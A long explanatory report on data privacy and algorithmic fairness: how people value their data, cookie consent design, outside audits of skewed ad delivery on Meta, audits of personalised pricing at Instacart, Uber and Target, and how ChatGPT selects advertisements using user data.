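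The bottom row partly reflects the pricing model. More people in the film group faced the highest price, so even random choices would have led to more mistakes there. Some people in the other group may also have paid for privacy for its own sake, since participants in a later test rated the risk questions as more sensitive than the film ratings (3.5 compared with 1.6 out of 10).

In a shop, the relevant data is more likely to resemble the film ratings. A shopper may guess that a retailer will charge her more if she looks at expensive shoes, but she is unlikely to know which of her other clicks predict what she will pay.

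### Why privacy has no single price

Researchers can ask how much people would pay to protect their data (willingness to pay) or how much they would need to receive to give it up (willingness to accept). For an ordinary product with a clear market price, the two amounts should be close. Erlei and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people demanded large sums to reveal sensitive facts but would not pay comparatively small sums to protect the same facts.

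Suppose a shopper refuses to pay $2 to stop a retailer selling her browsing history, but also refuses to sell it for $5. No single value fits both decisions, because the first implies that her privacy is worth less than $2 to her and the second that it is worth more than $5. One explanation is the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more when you own it. She treats privacy as something she has to buy in the first case and as something she already owns in the second. People will therefore tend to value their data more under a law that treats it as theirs than under one that lets companies collect it by default.

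Practical doubts widen the gap between what a customer would pay to protect her data and what she would demand to give it up. She may refuse to pay because she does not trust the retailer to keep its promise, or because other companies already have the same records. A low offer may then reflect her doubts about the protection more than the value she places on privacy. Her budget also limits what she can pay, but not what she can demand. Data externalities can also lower the price of her data, as in the economic models.

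Even in careful experiments, it is hard to separate the value people place on privacy from other influences on their choices. Erlei and colleagues let participants bid for a label that would remove the risk of a leak in a second round. The label could save them at most 15 coins, but people who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 on average. The researchers interpret this as strong demand for privacy protection, but average bids were much the same in the lottery group, where the purchase removed a financial risk unrelated to data. Participants could bid anything from 0 to 30, so people who picked a number near the middle would also have bid about 15.

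The change in participants' bids after they learned that a leak had occurred is better evidence. They raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins, while people who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. This suggests that people dislike a leak for reasons beyond its cost, but a change of a few cents in an artificial game can't be used as a general price for privacy.

### Whether clear terms lead to informed choices

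Farronato and colleagues argue that people's choices are reasonably well informed. Fewer than 4% of their participants were unsure what cookies do. About 70% named personalised advertisements as a benefit of sharing data, and 43% named loss of privacy as a cost. The most common reason for accepting cookies was trust in the website (38.6%), ahead of convenience (21.9%). People were also less likely to accept cookies on adult, political and government websites than on shopping sites, which suggests that they gave the choice some thought.

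The experiment with known risks supports this view for simple decisions. Its participants knew the odds, size and timing of the loss and had to answer questions correctly to show that they understood, whereas people rarely have such clear information when they make real choices about their data.

Disclosure worked less well when people had to predict how a model would use their answers. Everyone in the pricing experiment knew that their answers would affect the price, but those who rated films still made poor choices. Explaining more may not solve the problem. Bó and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hagenbach and Salas in which people chose which answers to hide from an algorithm designed to predict another answer. They made worse choices after the researchers explained how the algorithm worked.

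An informed choice can also allow more than the person wants. Few of Farronato and colleagues' participants selected particular types of cookie. Of those who did, 83% allowed cookies that remember preferences and support the site's functions, but only 7% allowed advertising cookies. These participants may care more about privacy than most people. Even so, people who click "accept all" may often want a working website more than they want behavioural advertising.

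Participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner and visited about 53 websites a week, so a banner on every site would take about six and a half minutes a week, and more detailed banners would take longer. When asked, 62.4% said they would prefer a single setting in their browser, while 13.4% preferred to choose site by site. A later version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports a follow-up survey that found similar preferences in separate American and European samples. The separate samples matter because people willing to install research software that monitors their browsing may be less concerned about privacy than others.

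Farronato and colleagues estimate that a browser setting would be worth $3.70 a week more to the average user than the best banner, mostly because it saves time. Among banners, treating a closed banner as acceptance does slightly better in their model than treating it as refusal, because most people accept anyway. The average user gains only 7 cents a week, while users who strongly dislike tracking lose about a dollar. These figures leave out data externalities.

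## Outside audits of who is shown which advertisement

People who click "accept all" may expect to see advertisements that suit them, but they cannot tell which ones they miss. If a platform shows a job advertisement mostly to men, the women who miss it and the employer who paid for it may not notice. Researchers look for such patterns with outside audits, in which they test a working system without access to its internals. In most audits of ad delivery, they buy advertisements as any customer could and study the platform's report on who saw them.

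### How an advertisement for everyone can reach mostly men

An advertiser can exclude women on purpose, but an audience can also become skewed when the advertiser excludes nobody. The platform auctions each view, and the winner depends on predicted clicks as well as bids. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta's software choose the bids.

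Suppose the software bids $2 per click for a job advertisement, and the score is again simply the bid times the predicted click rate.

| Source of the skew | Score for men | Best rival for men | Score for women | Best rival for women | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks differ (1.2% for men, 1.0% for women) | $0.024 | $0.022 | $0.020 | $0.022 | Only men |
| Competition differs (predicted clicks 1.1% for both) | $0.022 | $0.020 | $0.022 | $0.024 | Only men |

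In the first row, men are only slightly more likely to click, but they get every view because the highest score wins. In the second row, men and women are equally interested, but other advertisers will pay more to reach women. Real scores vary from person to person, so the results are rarely this extreme.

In a 2019 study, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found evidence of the second cause. They ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it at both sexes. It reached over 20% more men than women, although the women who saw it were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that young women cost more to reach because many advertisers want them, so software that maximises views for the money will favour men. The click rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the platform may have shown the advertisement to the women it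 predicted were most likely to click.

### Comparing two advertisements

The audience for a single advertisement is weak evidence of the platform's choices, because more men than women may have been online that day. Researchers can control for this with a paired audit, in which they run two advertisements that differ in one respect, such as the job on offer, at the same time and with the same budget and target audience. Both advertisements have access to the same people and face much the same competition. If one audience is 55% women and the other 45%, the gap probably comes from how the platform and its users respond to that difference. With 1,000 viewers each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points.

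Facebook reports viewers' gender and location but not their race. Auditors have worked around this with voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They might upload the names of Black voters from one half of the state and white voters from the other, so that a viewer's location indicates their race. They then repeat the test with the halves swapped, in case people in one half use Facebook more.

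Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran paired job and housing advertisements on Facebook to test who would see them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% men for lumber jobs and 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs. Some housing advertisements had an audience that was over 72% Black, compared with about 51% for others with the same targeting and budget.

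The skew appeared as soon as an advertisement began to run, before many people could have reacted to it. Ali and colleagues also made some images almost completely transparent, so people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. The skew remained, which suggests Facebook's software classified the images and predicted who would be interested. The researchers caution that they tested only their own advertisements and cannot say how Facebook delivers job or housing advertisements in general.

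Their results also leave open whether the skew was unlawful. More men than women may be qualified for lumber work, and US law may accept qualifications as a legitimate reason for a skewed audience. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore compared advertisements for jobs that required the same qualifications at employers with different balances of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, which had far more women. A gap between the audiences for these two jobs cannot come from a difference in required qualifications.

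They found a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. The LinkedIn result shows that the method does not find skew everywhere, though it does not prove that LinkedIn's delivery was neutral. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), the same three researchers used advertisements for real schools and found racial skew on Meta's platforms. By then, Meta had changed how it delivered housing, job and credit advertisements in response to earlier findings, but those changes did not cover education.

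### Why deleting race or sex does not remove the skew

Removing race and sex from the data that the software uses often fails to prevent skewed audiences, because other data can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for the missing trait. Suppose a platform has 1,000 male and 1,000 female users and does not record their sex. It shows an advertisement for mechanics to everyone who has visited a page about car repairs, which 60% of the men and 10% of the women have done. The audience is then 600 men and 100 women, or 86% men, although the software treats any two people with the same browsing history alike. Deleting the car-repair visits as well may not help much if the software can find similar patterns in people's other interests.

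Facebook's "lookalike" tool takes an advertiser's list of existing customers and finds other people who resemble them. After a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Facebook offered housing, job and credit advertisers a version called Special Ad Audiences, which did not use age, gender or postcode. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both tools and, as Imana and colleagues report, found that demographic bias persisted. For example, if an employer's current staff are mostly men, people who resemble them will tend to be men too.

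Deleting these traits also makes a skew harder to detect and correct. A platform that neither knows nor estimates its users' race cannot check whether Black and white users see the same housing advertisements.

### Meta's settlement and its Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case brought under the Fair Housing Act. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements, according to the Justice Department. It also had to remove targeting options related to race, sex and other traits the Act protects, and build the Variance Reduction System to reduce skew in the delivery of housing advertisements. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

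The system compares two sets of percentages. The eligible share is a group's share of all the advertisements that people in the target audience saw on Meta in the previous 30 days, from any advertiser. The delivered share is the group's share of views of the advertisement in question. "Variance" here has a simpler meaning than in statistics:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

where the sum runs over the groups. The result is the smallest share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two sets of percentages to match.

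Suppose a flat is advertised to 500 men, who each saw 40 advertisements in the past month, and 500 women, who each saw 60. The men account for 20,000 of the 50,000 views, so their eligible share is 40%.

| | Men | Women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 40% | 60% | |
| First 1,000 views of the advertisement | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Next 1,000 views, after the system adjusts bids | 30% | 70% | |
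| All 2,000 views | 42.5% | 57.5% | 2.5% |

After the first 1,000 views, the system raises bids for people whose views would reduce the variance, lowers them for others, or does both. Meta takes users' gender from what they have stated and estimates race from surname and postcode. The part of the system that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of the viewer and a recent measurement of the variance, with some noise added for privacy, but does not receive that viewer's gender or estimated race. It therefore relies on the same kinds of correlation that can cause skew.

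The settlement requires only a share of advertisements to meet the target. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta pays, checks compliance by recalculating the results from data that Meta supplies. It does not run test advertisements, so it cannot easily tell whether those data are accurate.

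*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) reports that the system was still running in July 2025. The Justice Department had announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Because Meta may reject housing advertisements without the label, they used advertisements for other products and services, including a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences were balanced by race and gender, and half of the 36 pairs tested each trait.

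Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

This is good evidence that the system makes audiences more alike, but weaker evidence that it gives them the right mix. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results for advertisements with the system switched on. If the system had pushed every advertisement towards the same wrong mix, their test would still have shown low variance. To stop the two versions competing with each other, they ran them on separate audiences, so some differences between individual pairs may come from rival advertisers.

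On average, the system also reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. The advertisement for the hair product was expected to reach mostly Black women. In four of its six comparisons, both of the groups compared (Black and white users, or men and women) saw less of it. Researchers call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without the disadvantaged group seeing more of the advertisement.

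Meta's voluntary extension of the system to jobs and credit seems to have changed audiences much less than its use for housing. The hair advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the advertisement was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement. This suggests that Meta applied a looser standard where the settlement did not bind it, but the test used only one product and three audiences, so it does not show how much the system changes typical job advertisements.

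Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement. It counts views rather than the number of people reached, so if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also gives every advertisement with enough views the same weight, whether 1,000 or a million people could see it. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers do not claim that Meta has done this.

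As an alternative, the researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. An ordinary landlord would find this hard to copy, because housing advertisers cannot select people by race or sex on Meta and may not know the make-up of their audience. Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes. The result suggests that much of the extra cost comes from how Meta designed its system, and that ads can reach a fairer audience without reaching fewer people.

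### European findings on job advertisements

Global Witness, a campaign group, posted real job advertisements on Facebook in the UK without choosing an audience by gender. The people who saw them were 96% male for the mechanic job, 75% male for the pilot job, 95% female for the nursery nurse job and 77% female for the psychologist job. The group also found that only 3% of people who saw Facebook's own job advertisements were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of its UK users. That figure is harder to interpret because Facebook, as the employer, may have chosen to target younger people.

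Global Witness later ran tests in several other countries. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across them, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% for stereotypically female ones. The tests deliberately used stereotyped jobs, so these figures are not averages for all vacancies. Unlike the comparison of Domino's and Instacart, the tests also did not control for qualifications.

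The tests were still enough to support a complaint in the Netherlands. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users, meaning that an apparently neutral practice put one gender at a disadvantage. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the Institute accepted that the research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute. Meta did not show that it had monitored its algorithm for stereotyping and corrected it where necessary.

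This approach makes up for much of what an outside audit lacks. Global Witness could not see why the audiences were skewed, but Meta could have provided evidence from its own records. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta acknowledged gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs. The ruling is not legally binding, though a court hearing the case would have to consider it.

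France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, found on 10 October 2025 that Facebook's system treated users differently by gender and that this was indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### Whether the skew reflects interest

Facebook told Global Witness that its system tries to show people the advertisements "they will be most interested in". This may explain part of the skew, since more men than women may want to work as mechanics. Outside auditors cannot easily test this explanation because they do not see the platform's predictions. Comparing click rates among the men and women who saw an advertisement would not settle the question, because the platform chose those viewers. A better test would show the advertisement to random samples of men and women and compare how many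 clicked, but the platform could do this far more easily than an outsider.

Even a real difference in average interest between men and women may not justify the resulting audience. In the first row of the earlier table, women would provide 45% of the clicks if equal numbers of men and women saw the advertisement, but the auction shows it to no women. A woman who wants the job may also miss it because women with similar browsing histories did not click on such advertisements, and the platform cannot learn from advertisements it never shows her.

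These audits measure who saw an advertisement, not who applied or got the job. Some of the women who did not see the advertisement for mechanics may have found the vacancy elsewhere, and others may not have wanted it. A skewed audience is therefore evidence of unequal access to information, but it does not show how many people lost an opportunity.

Ebadolahi suggests asking people which housing, job and credit advertisements they want to see and acting on their answers. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off predictions of relevance for these advertisements while keeping them for other advertisements. If a platform turned off these predictions for a random group of users, it could also measure how much of the skew comes from predicted interest. Any remaining skew might come from competition for viewers, as in Lambrecht and Tucker's study, and would need a different remedy.

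## Outside audits of personalised prices

Any shopper can audit a price, whereas auditors of ad delivery have to pose as advertisers. Explaining a price difference is harder. If two people see different prices for the same cereal, the seller may have used data about them or assigned the prices at random.

### The Instacart test

Instacart is a US service for ordering from supermarkets for delivery or collection. In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union tested whether Instacart customers all saw the same prices. They published the results that December as *Same Cart, Different Price*. In five tests, at three Safeway and two Target stores in four cities, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time, took screenshots and stopped before paying. Of the 437 people who reported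 prices, 193 sent files complete and accurate enough to analyse.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One Safeway in Washington, D.C. offered a dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

Most shoppers fell into groups whose members saw the same price for every item. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups, whose totals ranged from $81.24 to $86.78. A smaller November test of two products at 15 retailers found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

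Everyone in a test chose the same store, so differences between branches could not explain the price gaps. In one test the shoppers sat together in a conference room and still saw different prices, so their own location probably didn't matter either. Prices were also not significantly related to age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. But the researchers had data on past use only for the Target tests, and they did not examine which brands people had bought or viewed. The results make large price differences between demographic groups unlikely, but they do not rule out other uses of personal data.

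### Where the $1,200 figure comes from

The study's most quoted number is an annual "cost swing" of about $1,200 for a household of four. It starts from Instacart's own estimate that an adult's groceries cost $363 a month:

$363 × 4 people × 12 months × 7% ≈ $1,220

The 7% appears to be the gap between the highest and lowest totals in each test. The $1,200 is therefore the difference between a household that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest. It also assumes that both buy all their groceries through Instacart, that the gaps on about 20 products apply to everything else, and that the tests run all year.

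If Instacart reassigned people at random each week, weeks of higher and lower prices would mostly cancel out. Suppose a household spends $335 a week and each week has an even chance of paying 3.5% more or 3.5% less than average. After a year, about two-thirds of such households would have paid within $85 of the average total.

Even that comparison doesn't show whether the tests cost shoppers money overall, because the researchers did not know what the prices would have been without the tests. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at the highest price, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. If the normal price was $4.89, some shoppers got a discount and nobody paid extra. If it was $4.31, most shoppers paid more because of the test.

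In *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*, Instacart called the $1,200 claim "completely wrong" and rightly objected that the researchers had extrapolated from short tests to a full year. Its complaint about a "single, atypical basket" is less convincing, because the published totals show gaps of 4.5% to 8.4% at all five stores.

### Instacart's reply and the end of the tests

Instacart said it had assigned customers to prices at random, by product category and store location, so that retailers could learn how sensitive shoppers were to price. It said neither it nor its partners used personal, demographic or behavioural data to set item prices, but it told the researchers that food brands might use behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotions.

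In *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation to a United Nations working group, project members Gardner and Gedye (2026) contrasted this account with patents held by Instacart and by Eversight, the pricing company Instacart bought in 2022. The patents describe grouping customers by purchase history, age, income and household size. Instacart replied that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". A patent is weak evidence of what a company does, and the lack of any link between prices and demographics fits Instacart's explanation but doesn't prove it.

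Instacart ended all item price tests on 22 December 2025. It said that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices, although retailers could still charge different prices at different stores. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company had offered the tests since 2023 and would not say how many customers they had affected. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and brands can still test promotions on Instacart's customers. Instacart acknowledges that brands may use behavioural data for these promotions.

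Amazon faced a similar dispute in 2000. *Does everyone have a price?* (2025) cites a statement Amazon issued that September about "random price testing". Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, describe an Amazon test as personalising prices for frequent shoppers. Customers could not have told which description was right by comparing prices with each other.

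### How an audit can isolate the effect of personal data

Two people may see different prices because of a random test, their locations, a change in stock or the few minutes between their visits. To find out whether personal data affects the price, an auditor has to vary that data and hold the other factors fixed.

Suppose half of a group of volunteers see a box of cereal at $5 and half see it at $6. An auditor could create 400 new accounts, then use 200 chosen at random to view expensive brands for two weeks and the other 200 to view cheap ones. The auditor would then look up the cereal from all 400 accounts at the same store in the same minute, using the same type of device and location. The table shows how many accounts would be shown the $6 price under each explanation.

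| Cause of the difference | Accounts that viewed expensive brands (200) | Accounts that viewed cheap brands (200) | All accounts (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test | About 100 | About 100 | About 200 |
| Browsing history | 140 | 60 | 200 |

An auditor who doesn't know people's histories can see only the total, which is the same under both explanations. The auditor can distinguish the explanations only by comparing the two groups. With 200 accounts in each group, chance would produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points about one time in 20, so a gap of 40 points would be strong evidence that browsing history affected the price. With 20 accounts in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 30 points.

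Checking more products on the same accounts adds less evidence than it seems to, so auditors need more accounts instead. If a company assigns each account a complete price list, as Instacart seems to have done, the prices of 20 products on one account may reflect a single assignment.

Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to the customer, such as data centres holding slightly different prices. To account for this, Hannak and colleagues ran one version of each test twice. For example, an auditor might send two identical requests from Firefox and one from Safari. If 8% of prices differ between the two Firefox requests and 9% differ between Firefox and Safari, the browser hardly affects prices. If 25% differ between Firefox and Safari, it probably does.

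Artificial accounts may not behave enough like customers to trigger personalisation. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents operate the accounts, because those that follow fixed rules tend to act predictably. Even a realistic account lacks the years of purchases and data-broker records that a company may hold about a real person.

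### Travel and retail sites

Hannak and colleagues first recruited about 300 people to search 16 shopping and travel sites, and paired each with an automated browser that stored no cookies and ran the same searches at the same time. They found personalisation on nine sites but could not tell what had triggered it, because they did not know what each person had previously searched for or bought, as co-author Christo Wilson explained in TechCentral. They then created artificial users and changed one characteristic at a time.

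Many of the causes identified were simple. Cheaptickets and Orbitz offered members lower hotel prices. Travelocity charged iPhone users $15 less for about 5% of hotels, according to Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits*. Home Depot showed phone users products with an average price of $230, compared with $120 for people on computers. This is price steering, in which a site shows people different products or changes their order, without necessarily charging anyone more for the same item. Priceline, however, used people's past clicks and purchases to personalise its search results. Expedia and Hotels.com assigned people to groups as part of a test and steered some of them towards more expensive hotels. Someone simply comparing two customers could have mistaken this for profiling.

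Other studies have more often found price differences by location than by device. *Web Tracking* (2015) describes a 20-day study of 200 online sellers in which prices differed by up to 166% between locations but did not vary with the customer's browser or operating system. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) also reports repeatable price differences, but its researchers could not yet link them to people's personal information.

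*An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints* (Hupperich, Tatang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether hotel and car rental sites varied their prices by a user's location or device fingerprint. A fingerprint is a combination of details, such as screen size, language and installed plug-ins, that can help a website recognise a device. The researchers' software imitated 332 real fingerprints and used internet connections in different places. Prices varied with location, but the study found only isolated cases in which the fingerprint changed the price, and no systematic discrimination. Hannak and colleagues cite a study by Vissers and others that found no evidence of price discrimination on the websites of 25 major airlines.

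These null results are evidence against the idea that personalised prices were everywhere, but they are old, and a test of fingerprints is weak evidence about prices for logged-in customers with long purchase histories. Discounts for groups of customers are easier to find. In spot checks for Which?'s *Avoid this one expensive mistake when booking a hotel*, a weekend in Porto on Booking.com cost £206 on a laptop, £187 on a phone and £169 after signing in to a free loyalty scheme. Customers who know about such discounts can claim them, but they can't do the same with a price set from their browsing history.

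### Target's in-store prices

A test can show which data changes a price without showing why. In 2019 the Minnesota television station KARE 11 checked the prices of ten products in Target's app, first from the far end of a store's car park and then inside the store. Four cost more inside, by a total of $262, according to the station's report *The Target app price switch*. The station found no such change in the Macy's, Best Buy or Walmart apps.

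When customers turned off the app's access to their location, the app showed online prices even inside the store. This is close to a controlled test, because the same person can stand in the same place with the same phone and change only whether the app receives location data.

Target said that its app showed store prices in the store and online prices elsewhere, and that it would match the lower price on request. George John, a marketing professor, suggested that people who had already travelled to the store were willing to pay more. Both may be right, since a shop can set higher shelf prices for that reason. Either way, the app used location to choose between two price lists and did not need a profile of each customer.

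The gap varied by product. When Business Insider repeated the test with more than 20 items, nearly half changed price, mostly by less than a dollar, according to a version of its article published by Pulse Ghana. Target later changed the app to make its prices and price-matching policy clearer.

### Uber and Lyft fares

Ride prices are harder to audit than grocery prices because they can change from one second to the next. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers checked fares at nearly the same time. Across 30 routes, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%.

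The first published figure was 49.8%. Consumer Reports corrected it after learning that one volunteer had mistakenly priced advance reservations, which usually cost more. One person's error could change the result this much because the measure depends on the most extreme prices. Uber said in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that, in the partial data it had received, over 80% of fares before discounts were within 5% of the median for the route. Uber's figure and the corrected one can both be right if most fares are close together and a few are far from the rest.

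Discounts account for some of the spread in prices. At 8:26 one evening, 37 volunteers looked up the same Lyft ride in Atlanta. Most saw a starting fare of about $12.93 or $14.99, but after discounts the prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. Uber and Lyft deny using personal data to set base fares but acknowledge using it for promotions. An audit that records only the final price could not separate differences in base fares from differences in discounts.

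Uber argued that fares could have changed within the minute shown on a screenshot, and that dozens of people checking the same route might have looked like a rise in demand. Wilson, who has audited both companies' prices for San Francisco, doubted that so few people could have such a large effect. But Consumer Reports did not control for the supply of drivers or vary what the companies knew about each volunteer. It also does not dispute the companies' denial that they personalise base fares. Having two identical accounts request each ride at the same time would have shown how much fares vary for reasons unrelated to the customer.

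The correction also showed that a company can see much more than its auditors. On 16 June 2026 Uber said that it could not match the anonymised data it had received with its own records. By 25 June it had used test data from Consumer Reports to re-identify volunteers and find three mistakes. Outside auditors cannot inspect Uber's records, but regulators can demand answers. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, Instacart and Target, to explain how they set prices (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

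## Chatbots: company documents and tests of memory and advertising

Advertising in chatbots is so new that most of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies' own documents, such as help pages, privacy policies and instructions for advertisers. The instructions are often the most revealing, because advertisers need to know exactly which data to send and what it will do.

A company can also learn more from conversations than from clicks. A shopper who looks at trail shoes on a website leaves a record of the page, but she might tell a chatbot that she has taken up running since her divorce and can't spend more than $90.

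### How ChatGPT chooses advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, with logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. More expensive plans have no advertisements. By 21 October, OpenAI had extended the advertisements to 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements appear in a labelled box below the answer.

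Users can limit the data that OpenAI uses. The table is based on *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's questions and answers for users. "Memory" means details that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations.

| User's setting | What OpenAI can use to choose the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Personalisation on | Current chat, general location, language, past chats, memory and reactions to earlier advertisements |
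| Personalisation on, past chats and memory off | The same, without past chats and memory |
| Personalisation off | Current chat, general location and language |
| Ad-free version of the free plan | No advertisements, but fewer messages and no image generation |

*Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that ad personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it. OpenAI does not yet offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI commits to asking for consent before it personalises advertisements, but relies on its legitimate interests to show generic ones based on the current chat. Europeans who refuse personalisation will therefore still see advertisements related to their conversation unless they pay or accept the limits of the ad-free version, a choice that resembles the "consent or pay" model.

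OpenAI does not show advertisements near conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. It estimates age partly from when people use ChatGPT and what they discuss, so the protection for under-18s depends on profiling.

The rule on sensitive topics governs where an advertisement can appear, but it does not clearly prevent a conversation about diabetes on Monday from influencing the advertisement next to a recipe on Tuesday. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. That may rule out such cases, but OpenAI does not explain how it treats past sensitive chats when it selects advertisements.

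A WIRED reporter who tried the system found that the advertisements always matched the latest prompt. This suggests that the current chat strongly influences which advertisements appear, but one person's experience cannot show whether memory does too. An auditor could find out by adapting the cereal-price test described earlier, giving the two groups of accounts different past conversations instead of different browsing histories.

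### What advertisers send and receive

Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw an advertisement, clicked on it or then bought something. OpenAI does not give them users' names, chats or memories. Advertisers can send OpenAI much more detailed data.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains how an advertiser can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising codes, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. The advertiser can then aim a campaign at those people, exclude them, or multiply its maximum bid for them by 0.1 to 10. A shoe shop that normally bids up to $3 a click could bid up to $15 for its past customers. Targeting requires at least 25,000 matched users, though advertisers can use shorter lists for exclusion. The advertiser cannot see who matched.

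OpenAI tells users that it selects advertisements with "information that stays within ChatGPT". This is hard to reconcile with customer lists from outside ChatGPT. In the same answers, OpenAI mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" but doesn't say that these can include a list with the user's email address on it.

The news site 404 Media tested the feature by running its own advertisements. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI replied that being on a list does not by itself cause someone to see an advertisement, and that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it hashes readable addresses as advertisers upload them. Advertisers can keep using the matched audience after the file is deleted.

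If the shopper clicks on an advertisement in ChatGPT and buys a pair of shoes, the shop can also report the purchase to OpenAI. Its server can send the product, the price, her postcode, her IP address and a hashed version of her email address, as OpenAI's *Conversions API* sets out. Shops can also install the OpenAI Pixel, code that reports activity from the customer's browser. It can detect contact details that she types into a form and hash them before sending them. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, this feature is on by default for new pixels, and OpenAI planned to switch it on for existing ones on 17 August 2026 unless the advertiser opted out.

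OpenAI tells developers that it does not currently use Conversions API data to personalise advertisements for individuals. But its European policy lists information from advertisers among the data it may use for personalisation with consent. Both statements can be true, since companies often write policies that allow more than they currently do.

Zoltan reports that, in one test, the pixel on a US telehealth site sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. This is a single example, but it shows a gap in the protection for sensitive topics, because keeping advertisements away from health conversations does not stop OpenAI from receiving health information from other companies' websites.

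### The privacy policy of 30 April 2026

OpenAI rewrote its US privacy policy less than three months after the test began. PPC Land (2026) reports that this was the first version to state explicitly that the company may receive from advertisers information about people's purchases. The new policy also added "marketing partners" to the organisations with which OpenAI shares personal data.

Unlike the advertisements in ChatGPT, the sharing with marketing partners is meant to promote OpenAI's own products elsewhere, for example by showing someone on the free plan an advertisement for a subscription. In a help article, OpenAI lists what it shares: a cookie number, an IP address or a hashed email address or phone number, along with facts such as whether the person has signed up for the free plan. It does not share conversations or uploaded files.

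Users can opt out of ad tracking, but many may not know it is on. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* cites a check by WIRED, which found the setting already on for two free accounts but not for paying users. The check shows that the default existed, but two accounts are too few to show how widely it applied.

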